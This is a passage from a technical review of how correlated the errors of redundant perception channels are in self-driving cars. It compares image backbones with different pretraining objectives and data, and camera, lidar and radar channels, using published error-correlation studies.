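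ResNet-50 and ALIGN are nevertheless a much better pair than two similar networks. Averaging their outputs gave 83.4% accuracy, almost seven points above the better model, while averaging ResNet-50 with its retrained copy gave only 77.3%. The difference arises partly because ALIGN corrects more of ResNet-50's errors than the copy does, and partly because each model tends to be more confident on the images that it alone gets right. The average picks the correct answer in roughly 80% of disagreements between ResNet-50 and ALIGN, and roughly 60% of those between the two ResNets. A comparator that only checks for agreement would not benefit from this.

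Changing the objective alone reduced error correlation much less. The only two models in the objectives category, SimCLR and a small transformer trained to imitate another network, had an average inconsistency of 12.6%, compared with 11.7% for the 17 models that differ in architecture. SimCLR's errors were about as correlated with ResNet-50's as those of a supervised network with a different architecture.

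### What happens after training on the same labels

The two lowest correlations in the table come from zero-shot models, but a pedestrian detector has to learn from task data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested ALIGN with an output layer trained on ImageNet labels. Training the layer lowered ALIGN's error rate from 24.5% to 15.3%, but lowered the share of images that both it and ResNet-50 got wrong only from 12.5% to 11.0%. Most of the errors that training removed were ones that ResNet-50 had not made, so ρ rose to 0.48 even though the pair had become slightly safer. CLIP-L showed almost the same pattern.

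*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller et al., 2023) cites earlier work by Andreassen et al., which found that fine-tuning substantially reduces the diversity gained from different pretraining. Two teams should therefore measure error correlation between their finished detectors, because measuring it between the backbones before task training will probably understate it.

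Wrong labels distort the ImageNet figures in the opposite direction. Peychev and colleagues report an estimate that more than 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Many other images show several objects but have only one label, so a model can correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong. If ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN both gave the true answer on every mislabelled image, their ρ on the remaining images would be about 0.22 instead of 0.37. For ResNet-50 and its retrained copy, the same correction would lower ρ only from 0.76 to 0.71. The benefit of diverse pretraining could therefore be larger than the table suggests, though models trained on ImageNet have probably learned some of its labelling mistakes.

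### Different objectives, similar mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in their 2021 comparison of human and machine vision. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The eight self-supervised models all used contrastive training and a ResNet-50 architecture, and each had an output layer trained on labels.

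On sketches, most models made highly consistent errors with one another, whether they were supervised or self-supervised, convolutional networks or transformers. People made different errors. The self-supervised networks were about as accurate on distorted images as supervised ones, except for three versions of SimCLR, which were more accurate on noisy and low-contrast images. Supervised networks trained on the same kinds of altered photographs as SimCLR did just as well, so the benefit came from the alterations and not from the objective.

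This largely agrees with the ImageNet results. A ρ of 0.65 between SimCLR and ResNet-50 means the two share most of their mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues emphasised that inconsistency rose from the 8.5% seen when a network is retrained, while Geirhos and colleagues emphasised how much overlap remained. That overlap matters more for a second safety channel. But neither study tested masked-image training or self-distillation, so their findings on self-supervision apply mainly to contrastive methods.

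Researchers have also asked whether models fail for the same reasons. The ImageNet-X annotations by Idrissi and colleagues record how each photograph differs from a typical example of its class, such as by an unusual pose, background or lighting, so researchers can compare many models on the same kinds of difficulty. Peychev and colleagues automatically sorted the errors of 962 models. In some errors, the model confused two very similar classes. Others involved an atypical example or a misleading cue, and the most serious had no such explanation.

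A model's overall accuracy largely predicted what proportion of its errors fell into each category, across architectures and pretraining datasets, and knowing the training method improved the prediction comparatively little. However, models with more pretraining data made fewer serious errors than others of equal accuracy. Two models can have the same proportion of misleading-cue errors but make them on different photographs, so similar proportions are weaker evidence of a common cause than a count of joint failures would be. They do suggest that a new objective will not remove a whole category of mistakes.

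### Objective or data

CLIP and ALIGN differ from an ImageNet classifier in both their objective and pretraining images. Much of the evidence suggests the images matter more.

BiT, one of the more accurate models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested, is a ResNet trained on JFT labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It keeps the supervised objective but changes the data. Its ρ with the standard ResNet-50 is about 0.52, compared with 0.50 for CLIP-L and 0.48 for ALIGN when both have trained output layers. The three models differ in accuracy, which limits how high ρ can go. As a fraction of its maximum, ρ is 63% for BiT, 66% for CLIP-L and 63% for ALIGN. By this measure, supervised training on other photographs reduced the correlation with ResNet-50's errors as much as image-text training did.

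CLIP was relatively good at recognising human-made objects, and ResNet-50 at recognising animals and other natural things. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found a similar division between CLIP and SimCLR, even though both use a contrastive loss. They suspect it comes from how OpenAI collected CLIP's training images.

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that models trained on similar images use the same shortcuts, cues that work on the dataset but not in general. They tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with several other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a painting, and BagNet-9, whose architecture restricts it to small patches of the image. The table shows error consistency (κ), which is 0 for independent errors.

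| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small transformer, same training images | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, same training images | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

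Changing the training images lowered κ more than switching to VGG-16 did on all five sets, although the difference on silhouettes was small. Accuracy probably explains part of the effect, because a network trained on stylised images should recognise them much better than one that has never seen them, and κ moves towards zero when accuracies differ. BagNet-9 shows that a sufficiently restrictive architecture can also make errors less correlated, but a network limited to small patches loses information that a detector needs.

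Some models trained on very large datasets, including CLIP and SWSL, fell outside the cluster of models that make similar errors on sketches, and their mistakes were more human-like. SWSL has a standard convolutional architecture and no image-text loss, but it was trained on 940 million images.

Pretraining on more data does not always make errors less correlated. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested a small transformer pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that overlaps heavily with ImageNet. Its ρ with ResNet-50 was about 0.65, no lower than that of the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the second set of images should come from a different source.

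The objective may still matter in combination with other choices. Geirhos and colleagues found that a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 performed very poorly on altered images, whereas the transformer version came close to human accuracy. They concluded that neither the loss nor the architecture alone explained CLIP's behaviour. They also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP, but this did not make it more robust.

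A decisive experiment would pretrain one architecture with two objectives on each of two unrelated image collections, fine-tune all four networks on the same task, and count how often each pair fails together. Each comparison above lacks part of this design. A carmaker still has good reason to change both the objective and the source of the images. If it can change only one, the evidence favours changing the source of the images.

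### Why different features are weak evidence

Studies of internal features seem to show the opposite, that the objective matters most. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets using centered kernel alignment, the similarity score that Neyshabur and colleagues used. Models grouped mainly by objective. Image-text models had the most similar features, whatever their architecture or training data.

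The study could not fully separate the effects of objective and data, because only image-text models had trained on the largest collections and no image-text model had trained on ImageNet. Its title refers only to whether two models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. Ciernik and colleagues found that this held most reliably for pairs of self-supervised models, and least reliably for pairs of one image-text and one supervised model. A carmaker considering a pair of the latter kind therefore cannot assume that a comparison on general photographs will hold for street scenes.

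Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of models that were both accurate and dissimilar on ImageNet, but none on datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers. They suggest that fewer strategies succeed on a narrow task. If so, two good pedestrian detectors might converge on the same features even if their backbones were pretrained differently.

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers trained 101 models and also used 25 public ones, 18 for images and 7 for text. In the main part of the study, every network started from DINOv3 weights and trained on the same 121,135 chest X-rays, and only the objective and random seed varied. The researchers then found each test image's ten nearest neighbours in each network's feature space and counted how many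 of these neighbours two networks shared.

| Objective | Neighbours shared by two networks with different seeds |
|---|---|
| Labels | 6% |
| Masked image | 41% |
| Self-distillation | 57% |
| Contrastive, image-image | 61% |
| Contrastive, image-report | 65% |

These figures are for the smaller of two network sizes. Networks trained with different objectives shared 9% on average. The choice of patients had little effect, as two image-image contrastive networks trained with the same seed on entirely separate patients shared 78%. But all the patients came from one hospital, so the data changed much less than it would if captioned web images replaced ImageNet.

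ResNet-50 and its retrained copy share over 80% of their errors on ImageNet, so the table is not a reliable measure of redundancy. It would imply that two label-supervised networks with different seeds make an excellent pair. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also found that the networks' information overlapped far more than their neighbours did. They fitted a linear map from one public model's features to another's on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays. A classifier built for one model kept an average of 98.7% of its original score when it ran on features translated from the other.

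General-purpose backbones are similarly compatible. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3. They joined the early layers of one frozen backbone to the later layers of the other through a small trainable layer. The hybrids worked well after they trained this layer first to reproduce the second backbone's final features and then to do the task. On a satellite-image task, joining the models near the end gave about 72% accuracy in either direction, compared with 52% to 54% when they were joined after only two of the 24 layers.

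To check whether the extra layer alone explained the gain, the researchers inserted the same layer into each backbone separately. The hybrids still did better, so each model seems to contribute something that the other lacks. That is encouraging for a system that merges two backbones, but it is little evidence of how often two separate channels would fail together. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared feature similarity with error consistency for several models and found no close relationship. This is consistent with the results of Neyshabur and colleagues, whose clip-art networks made similar errors despite very different features.

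### Shared failures among current backbones

*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 current public backbones perform on the same segmentation cases. In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as a tumour in a medical image, and a Dice score from 0 to 1 measures how well the outline overlaps the correct one. Choi and colleagues froze the backbones, trained four small output layers on each and correlated the Dice scores case by case.

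Five of the backbones have the same general architecture but different pretraining: DINOv2 (self-distillation), MAE (masked image), DeiT (supervised), and CLIP and BiomedCLIP (image-text). The table compares pairs of output layers that share a backbone with pairs whose layers are on two different backbones from these five.

| Structure outlined | Same backbone | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
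| Bowel polyp | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Heart chamber | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Brain tumour | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Optic cup | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Optic disc | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Different pretraining lowered the correlation on every task, but by very different amounts. The two low values come from the same 95 photographs of the eye, so they don't confirm each other independently. The backbones also differ in training data, and Choi and colleagues do not attribute the effect to the objective.

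In a larger group of 17 backbones, the average correlation between relatives, such as the small and large versions of DINOv2, was 0.09 to 0.21 higher than that between backbones from unrelated families, depending on the task. Two sizes of one model are therefore a poor choice for redundant channels, even though their weights differ.

Dice correlations are not values of ρ, but Choi and colleagues also converted the scores into failures by counting roughly the worst third of results. They summarised the correlation of these failures as an effective number of models:

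effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

where M is the actual number of models and ρ the average correlation between their failures. Groups of four different backbones had an average effective number between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task. This corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5 at worst and 0.1 at best.

Fine-tuning did not reliably reduce the correlation between backbones. For the optic cup, the average Dice correlation between different backbones rose from 0.31 when frozen to between 0.58 and 0.66 after full fine-tuning, and the effective number of models fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. For polyps, the correlation hardly changed. Fine-tuning tends to make errors less alike in teams that share one checkpoint, but when the backbones already differ, training both on the same task data can make their errors more alike. Because the worst third was redefined after fine-tuning, these figures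 do not show whether failures below a fixed standard became more or less frequent.

*CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) looked for images that are difficult for many backbones. It called an X-ray that shows a disease discordant if a backbone's features place it closer to X-rays without the disease than to others with it. The sets of discordant X-rays from eleven backbones, including DINOv3, SigLIP 2, a supervised network and an untrained one, overlapped more than chance would produce in 655 of 660 comparisons. The researchers note that wrong labels, intrinsically difficult cases and shared image processing could each cause such overlap.

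They then combined the classifiers built on the 11 frozen backbones. On 263 diseased X-rays that were discordant for most backbones, a single classifier missed 43% on average and a majority vote missed 42%. Reporting disease whenever any classifier did so reduced the misses to 5%, because each classifier catches some cases that others miss. But it also raised false alarms on 88% of healthy X-rays, which is far too many to be usable. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian follows the same rule.

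### What the second-best backbone costs

Choosing a different backbone usually means accepting slightly lower accuracy. In the chest X-ray experiment by Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, which held the images constant, image-report matching did best, with an average AUROC of 0.825. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. Training on labels came second at 0.797, and image-image contrastive training came last at 0.734. The alternatives to image-report matching therefore scored 0.03 to 0.09 lower.

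In *CANDOR*, the top two public chest backbones scored almost the same, with 0.722 for a supervised network and 0.718 for RAD-DINO, which is self-supervised. The best image-text chest model scored 0.695. Among general-purpose backbones, the best DINOv3 version scored 0.664 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.655. The gap between general-purpose backbones can be wider on unfamiliar material. On the satellite images that Mai and colleagues used, simple output layers gave 53.5% accuracy with SigLIP 2 and 46.7% with DINOv2.

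The closest evidence for object detection comes from Siméoni and colleagues, who compared leading detectors with DINOv3 and two other backbones. The detectors' scores differed by only 0.3 points on familiar images, so the second-best choice loses almost no accuracy there. On shifted images, the scores differed by up to 2.7 points. Smaller models that fit in a car may differ more.

The ImageNet correlations roughly indicate how much accuracy a team can give up in exchange for less correlated errors. Suppose a second network of the same kind has a ρ of 0.76 and an error rate of 1%. Replacing it with one that lowers ρ to 0.65, as SimCLR did, reduces joint failures if the replacement's error rate is below about 1.4%. If ρ falls to 0.54, as it did with CLIP-S, the limit is about 2%. Both limits assume that the correlations carry over to a task with far fewer errors, which nobody has shown for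 pedestrian detection.

Selecting backbones by accuracy and family name does not reliably prevent correlated errors. Choi and colleagues simulated this approach by taking the most accurate backbone from each family and keeping the best four. On separate test cases, the four had an effective number below two in 65% of trials. A team can instead compute the features of a dozen frozen backbones once, train a small output layer on each and count joint failures for every pair on the same labelled street scenes. It should then fine-tune the most promising pairs and count again, scoring night, rain and snow separately.

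## Different input modalities

Two backbones that process the same camera image are both limited by what the image contains. If a pedestrian is barely visible in the image, a different pretraining objective will not help much. A channel with another kind of sensor measures the scene differently, so a condition that makes one channel fail may not affect the other.

### How each sensor detects an object

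A camera collects light from the sun, street lamps or headlights that the scene reflects. It records colour and fine texture but does not measure distance, so a network must infer it from cues such as size and perspective. A lidar emits pulses of near-infrared light and times their return. A pulse that returns after time t has hit something at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light. The resulting cloud of points shows the shape and position of objects but not their colour.

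A radar does much the same with radio waves about 4 millimetres long. The shift in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. But radar points are very sparse, which can make detection difficult, according to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025).

The table shows how some common difficulties affect each sensor.

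| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Little light to record | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun | Glare | Stray light can hide returns | No effect |
| Fog or snow | Low contrast | Weak and false returns | Little effect |
| Heavy rain or spray | Blur and low contrast | Weak and false returns | Weaker echoes, some clutter |
| Object behind another | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden |
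| Small or distant object | Few pixels | Few points | Weak echo |
| Stationary object | Little effect | May blend into the background | May blend into the background |

All three sensors collect less information about objects farther away. The numbers of pixels and lidar points on an object fall with the square of its distance, and the strength of its radar echo falls with the fourth power. For example, the cars that recorded the nuScenes driving dataset carried a lidar with 32 beams about 1.3 degrees apart. Around seven beams hit a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian at 10 metres, but only one or two at 50 metres.

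Occlusion is a shared cause of errors because the sensors sit close together on the same car. A parked van that hides a child from the camera usually hides the child from the lidar too. Radar waves sometimes reach a hidden vehicle by bouncing off the road, but in one evaluation in *Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2022), radar still missed 7.4% of objects because of occlusion. It also missed some unobstructed vehicles because no reflection came back.

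Some objects are difficult for several sensors because of their material. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) names poorly reflecting objects and strong gusts of rain as conditions that could make redundant sensors fail together. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) cites an earlier study that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both cameras and lidar.

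### A dark-clothed pedestrian at night in rain

Suppose a person in a black coat is standing in an unlit road, 50 metres ahead of the car, in heavy rain.

The camera depends on light from the headlights, which has to cross the rain, reflect off the coat and cross the rain again. If the rain lets through 80% of light over 50 metres, the round trip alone reduces the light to 64%, and the coat absorbs most of what reaches it. Raindrops near the car also scatter light back into the lens, which brightens the background and reduces contrast, and water on the lens blurs the image. The coat may then be almost indistinguishable from the road behind it, regardless of which backbone processes the image.

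The lidar supplies its own light, so darkness is not a problem, but its pulses make the same round trip through the rain. Many black dyes reflect near-infrared light well, while carbon black does not, so two coats that look identical to a person can reflect very different amounts of the lidar's light. At this distance, only one or two beams of a 32-beam lidar hit the pedestrian. Filters that remove false returns from raindrops may also remove the few points that came from the coat.

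Radar is unaffected by darkness and the colour of the coat, and rain weakens its signal only moderately. However, a person reflects much less radar energy than a car does, and radar cannot use speed to separate someone standing still from the road surface and nearby signposts. A parked car next to them could mask their echo. Even if the radar detects them, its data may be too coarse to show that they are a person.

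At night, the camera and lidar have more in common than by day, because both rely on light that the car emits and the pedestrian reflects. Radar therefore complements the camera better than lidar does. But if the car brakes only when two of its three sensors agree, a radar detection alone is not enough to make it brake.

Rain also makes late detection more dangerous. Werling and colleagues point out that it both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and reduces the road's friction. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, but about 24 metres if the wet road allows only 4 m/s².

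### Separate channels and fused inputs

A car can have several kinds of sensor but only one perception channel. In a fused design, one network receives camera images and lidar points together and produces one list of objects. With separate channels, each sensor has its own network that produces its own list of objects, and the system combines only these lists.

Berk and colleagues (2017) distinguish redundant sensors from complementary ones. If a camera identifies an object and a radar locates it, neither can replace the other. The trade publication Electronics360 gives the example of a Tesla Model S that failed to identify a light-coloured truck crossing the road as an obstacle. The car had a radar, but Tesla had not fully configured the car's perception system for redundancy.

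Fusion usually improves accuracy. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, report a mean average precision (average precision averaged over the object classes) of 67.3 to 72.1 for four fused detectors on nuScenes, compared with 65.5 for a lidar-only detector and 55.0 for a camera-only one. A fused network can combine two weak signals into a detection, whereas separate channels may each discard their weak signal and both miss the object.

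In return, the developer can no longer argue from redundancy. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a single network that fuses all sensors can only be tested directly, as a whole, so it cannot benefit from the reduction in test data that independent channels would allow. Cao and colleagues note that the learned weights determine how much a fused network relies on each sensor at each location, and engineers cannot look this up before deployment.

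Fusing sensors can make them depend on the same pretrained model. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a separate encoder for each sensor, with all encoders feeding a shared set of features. They compare the encoders' independence to the absence of common causes that ISO 26262 requires. In their implementation, however, software projects the lidar points onto the camera image and passes the combined data through one vision transformer. They consider it an advantage that this works with existing pretrained vision-language models unchanged, but it weakens redundancy because both sensors then depend on the same checkpoint. They leave verifying independence to future work.

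Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the opposite approach. The company says it built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. It also says that keeping the two channels separate reduces the validation data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands, but the description gives no measured error correlation to support this.

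BMW's system, as Werling and colleagues describe it, has a comfort channel that fuses all the sensors for ordinary driving. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels check whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the system switches to a safe fallback if at least two of them report a violation. The networks in these three channels are trained on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely.

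A two-out-of-three vote fails when any two channels miss the same obstacle, so one correlated pair can greatly increase its failure rate. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes fail to separate stationary objects from the background. If camera, radar and lidar channels each miss 1% of obstacles independently, the vote fails on about 0.03% of obstacles. If radar and lidar misses instead have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, and camera misses are independent of both, it fails on about 0.32%. Combining radar and lidar in one channel, as Mobileye does, confines their shared weakness to that channel. The camera channel can then detect obstacles that both radar and lidar miss, but this only helps if the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle.

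### Networks that view a digit from different angles

Gottschalk and colleagues tested the effect of different inputs on a very small scale. They used 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted into three-dimensional point clouds on a 16 × 16 × 16 grid. For each of five networks, they rotated the digits by a different fixed angle and flattened them into two-dimensional images, so the networks classified the same digits seen from different directions. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

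The table compares these networks with five that received identical images of handwritten letters from EMNIST. The researchers trained each network in both groups individually. The joint failure rate for a typical pair is calculated from the average accuracy and correlation.

| | 3D digits, different angles | EMNIST letters, identical images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ρ | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of single networks | 70–82% | About 91% |
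| Both networks in a pair wrong (calculated) | 11% | 6% |
| All five networks wrong | 3% | 4% |

The digit networks' errors were much less correlated than the letter networks' errors, but a pair of digit networks would still fail together more often than a pair of letter networks, because each digit network is wrong so often. The advantage of different views appears only with more than two networks. Combining all five raised accuracy on the digits to 89%, well above the best single network, but barely improved accuracy on the letters. Even so, all five digit networks were wrong at the same time about 30 times as often as independent networks with the same accuracies would be.

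Training the digit networks to make different errors did not help. A strong penalty on shared mistakes lowered the mean ρ to 0.15, but four of the five networks then classified fewer than 40% of digits correctly.

The comparison does not show how much of the difference in ρ comes from the viewing angle. The two groups had different tasks, accuracies and amounts of training data, and in no group did every network receive the 3D digits from the same angle. Some angles may also have hidden strokes that distinguish one digit from another, which would add errors in one network without correcting any in the others.

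The experiment provides little evidence about real sensors. Its five images are projections of one clean point cloud, so they resemble five cameras around an object more than a camera, a lidar and a radar. No rain, darkness or dirt affects them, and nothing blocks the view. Errors in real sensors could be less correlated because the sensors rely on different physics, or more correlated because they share weather and line of sight. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not apply directly to physically different sensors. They conclude only that developers can't simply assume independence.

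### How often cameras and lidars miss the same objects

Few published studies report how often different sensors miss the same object on real roads. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* that errors in different sensors are correlated, but listed the size of this dependence among the unsolved problems.

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on cameras and lidar. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded whether both, only one or neither found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table shows miss rates and ρ calculated from the published share of objects in each category.

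| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
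| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The two detectors use entirely different kinds of input, yet their misses are clearly correlated in all four distance bands. The correlation is lowest within 10 metres, where a miss leaves the least time to react, and rises steadily with distance, as the physics suggests. But differences between the bands account for only about a quarter of the overall covariance. Occlusion and object size probably explain some of the rest.

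Cao and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that predict when both detectors will miss an object. When a pedestrian was far away and had few lidar points, both detectors missed the person 82% of the time. The camera was more likely to be the only detector to find an object when the object was small. This happened for 13.7% of pedestrians and 16.8% of traffic cones, but just 2.9% of trucks. These camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, where lidar points have thinned out but the image still shows enough detail.

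The miss rates are far too high for a safety system, partly because the definition of a miss was strict. A detection counted only if its box and the true box, seen from above, overlapped by more than 30% of their combined area. A detector that placed a 70-centimetre-wide pedestrian 40 centimetres to one side therefore counted as missing that person, although a car would still brake. The rule especially penalises cameras, which estimate distance less precisely.

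Kuznietsov and colleagues used a looser rule, which accepted any correctly classified detection within 2 metres of the object's centre, and a lower confidence threshold. TransFusion-L then found 85% of pedestrians in nuScenes, compared with 49% in Cao and colleagues' count. Before calculating ρ, a carmaker should therefore define a miss by whether the car could still have stopped in time.

Both detectors in the table were also developed for nuScenes, so shared task data may have contributed to the correlation. To isolate the effect of different sensors, researchers would need to compare this pair's ρ with that of two camera detectors, using the same objects and the same definition of a miss. The ρ values for image classifiers in earlier sections cannot replace that comparison because they come from different tasks and error rates.

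If a ρ of 0.16 carried over to two channels that each miss 1% of pedestrians, which nobody has shown, both would miss the same pedestrian in 0.17% of cases, 17 times as often as independent channels. Calculations in the 2017 paper by Berk and colleagues suggest that the correlation may need to be much lower. They considered three hypothetical sensors that each make one dangerous error in 10 million hours and decide by majority vote. With a ρ of 0.00001, the system would fail about 7 million times as often as with independent sensors, though still far less often than a single sensor.

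### Which conditions camera and lidar detectors share

Kuznietsov and colleagues examined three camera and three lidar detectors to find which conditions were associated with missed pedestrians in nuScenes. Distance mattered most for the camera detectors. The lidar detectors depended more on posture and speed and found moving pedestrians more easily than people who were standing, sitting or lying down. Occlusion affected all six detectors.

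These results partly support the case for using different sensors, because the camera and lidar detectors have different main weaknesses. They also show that lidar can't be relied on to cover every blind spot of an image backbone. For example, a camera detector may miss a person lying in the road, who can also be hard for a lidar detector to detect.

Weather, time of day and location had only weak effects on these detectors. This is consistent with the physics, because averages over a whole dataset can hide what happens in rare heavy rain. The study analysed each detector separately, so it doesn't show how their errors coincide. None of the studies cited here reports joint misses by weather or lighting, or between radar and either of the other sensors. Researchers could use the rain and night recordings in nuScenes to split Cao and colleagues' counts by weather and lighting.

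Suppose two channels each miss 0.5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 20% in heavy rain, which accounts for 2.5% of encounters, and that their misses are independent within each condition. Each channel then misses about 1% of pedestrians overall, but both miss the same one in 0.10% of encounters, ten times as often as if their misses were independent overall. Almost all of these joint misses happen in heavy rain. If the car does not drive itself in heavy rain, the joint miss rate falls to 0.0025%.

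In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues similarly assume that the system monitors extreme weather and either hands control to the driver or brings the car to a safe state. They also estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, since the scenario itself can be a common cause of failure. They consider the remaining dependence difficult to estimate because failures are so rare.

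Another obstacle is the cost of establishing which objects were present. Researchers have tried to estimate sensor reliability without labels, using the agreement between redundant sensors. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* compared such estimates for five overlapping sensors with labelled data and found that they were close but not exact. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu et al., 2023) applied the idea to the Waymo dataset and found that the estimates were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. Agreement between sensors also does not reveal when they all miss the same object.

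### What a second modality costs

Each additional sensor needs space on the car, power, calibration and cleaning, and a separate channel needs its own processing. None of the studies cited here gives hardware prices. Redundancy may not reduce the development effort for each channel. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 allows a lower integrity level only if each channel can meet the original safety requirement by itself. Their perception channels are too uncertain for that, so each must keep the original level.

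Labelling costs depend on whether the channels share data. If three channels each need 10,000 labelled frames of their own, Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate of cost per frame implies a total of about €23,000 to €675,000. When a camera and a lidar record the same scene, one three-dimensional box can serve as a label for both. This saves money, but if the annotator overlooks a pedestrian, both networks are trained on the same mistake. Lidar and radar networks have fewer public checkpoints to start from, and some lidar backbones are trained to copy the features of an image backbone, so they can inherit its blind spots.

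Accuracy can differ greatly between sensors. In Kuznietsov and colleagues' tests, the camera detectors found 52% to 57% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors found 63% to 85%. According to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets*, the best camera-only method ranked 75th of 338 on the nuScenes detection leaderboard in 2025. The top 67 methods all used lidar and outperformed the best method that combined camera and radar.

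The weaker sensor can still detect objects that the stronger one misses. *VaLID* (2024) found that lidar detectors outperformed camera detectors on KITTI, an older driving dataset, but that camera models detected some objects a lidar detector had missed. In Cao and colleagues' data, adding the camera channel would eliminate 27% of the lidar channel's pedestrian misses if the car acted on a detection from either channel. The car would then also act on both channels' false alarms. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that 27% to 31% of the camera detectors' pedestrian detections were false, compared with 12% to 29% for lidar.

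For some tasks, lidar and radar cannot provide redundancy for a camera. A lidar can locate a traffic light, but it measures reflected pulses of its own light, so it cannot tell whether the lamp is red or green. Radar cannot either. Nor can they tell whether brake lights or indicators are on, or read most of the text on road signs. A radar-lidar channel can provide redundancy for avoiding collisions, but to obey signals it needs another source of information, such as a radio message from the traffic light. Without one, redundancy for traffic lights requires two camera channels, and developers again have to consider whether their backbones come from the same checkpoint.

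## What the channels still share after their weights are separated

Two channels that share no pretrained weights can still have a common origin. Their backbones may have been trained on the same photographs or trained to imitate the same third model, and both teams may later train on the same labels. The table lists six such links and shows whether each of the four design choices removes them. "Partly" means the choice can weaken the link without removing it.

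| Link between the channels | One channel from scratch | Different objectives | Full fine-tuning | Different modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining images | Yes | No | Partly | Usually |
| One model copied another | Yes | No | Partly | Usually |
| Overlapping objectives | Yes | Partly | Partly | Usually |
| Lidar network copied image features | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Same task labels | No | No | No | No |
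| Same validation images | No | No | No | No |

A different modality usually cuts the first three links, but not if an image model taught the lidar network.

### Overlapping pretraining images

Developers of large backbones usually publish the size of their image collection and how they gathered it, but not the full set of images.

| Backbone | Size of collection | Disclosed source |
|---|---|---|
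| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | The internet |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion images | WebLI, with 90% of training pairs from English web pages |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | A pool of 1.2 billion web images, plus public datasets |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion images, plus smaller sets | Public Instagram posts, plus public datasets |

CLIP and SigLIP 2 probably share some training photographs, because both collections come from the web, but outsiders can't count how many. More is known about DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues added ImageNet and Mapillary Street-level Sequences, a public collection of street photographs, to the Instagram images, and used only the 1,000-category version of ImageNet for a tenth of the training. A supervised ImageNet network therefore shares all its pretraining images with DINOv3, even though the two have different training objectives.

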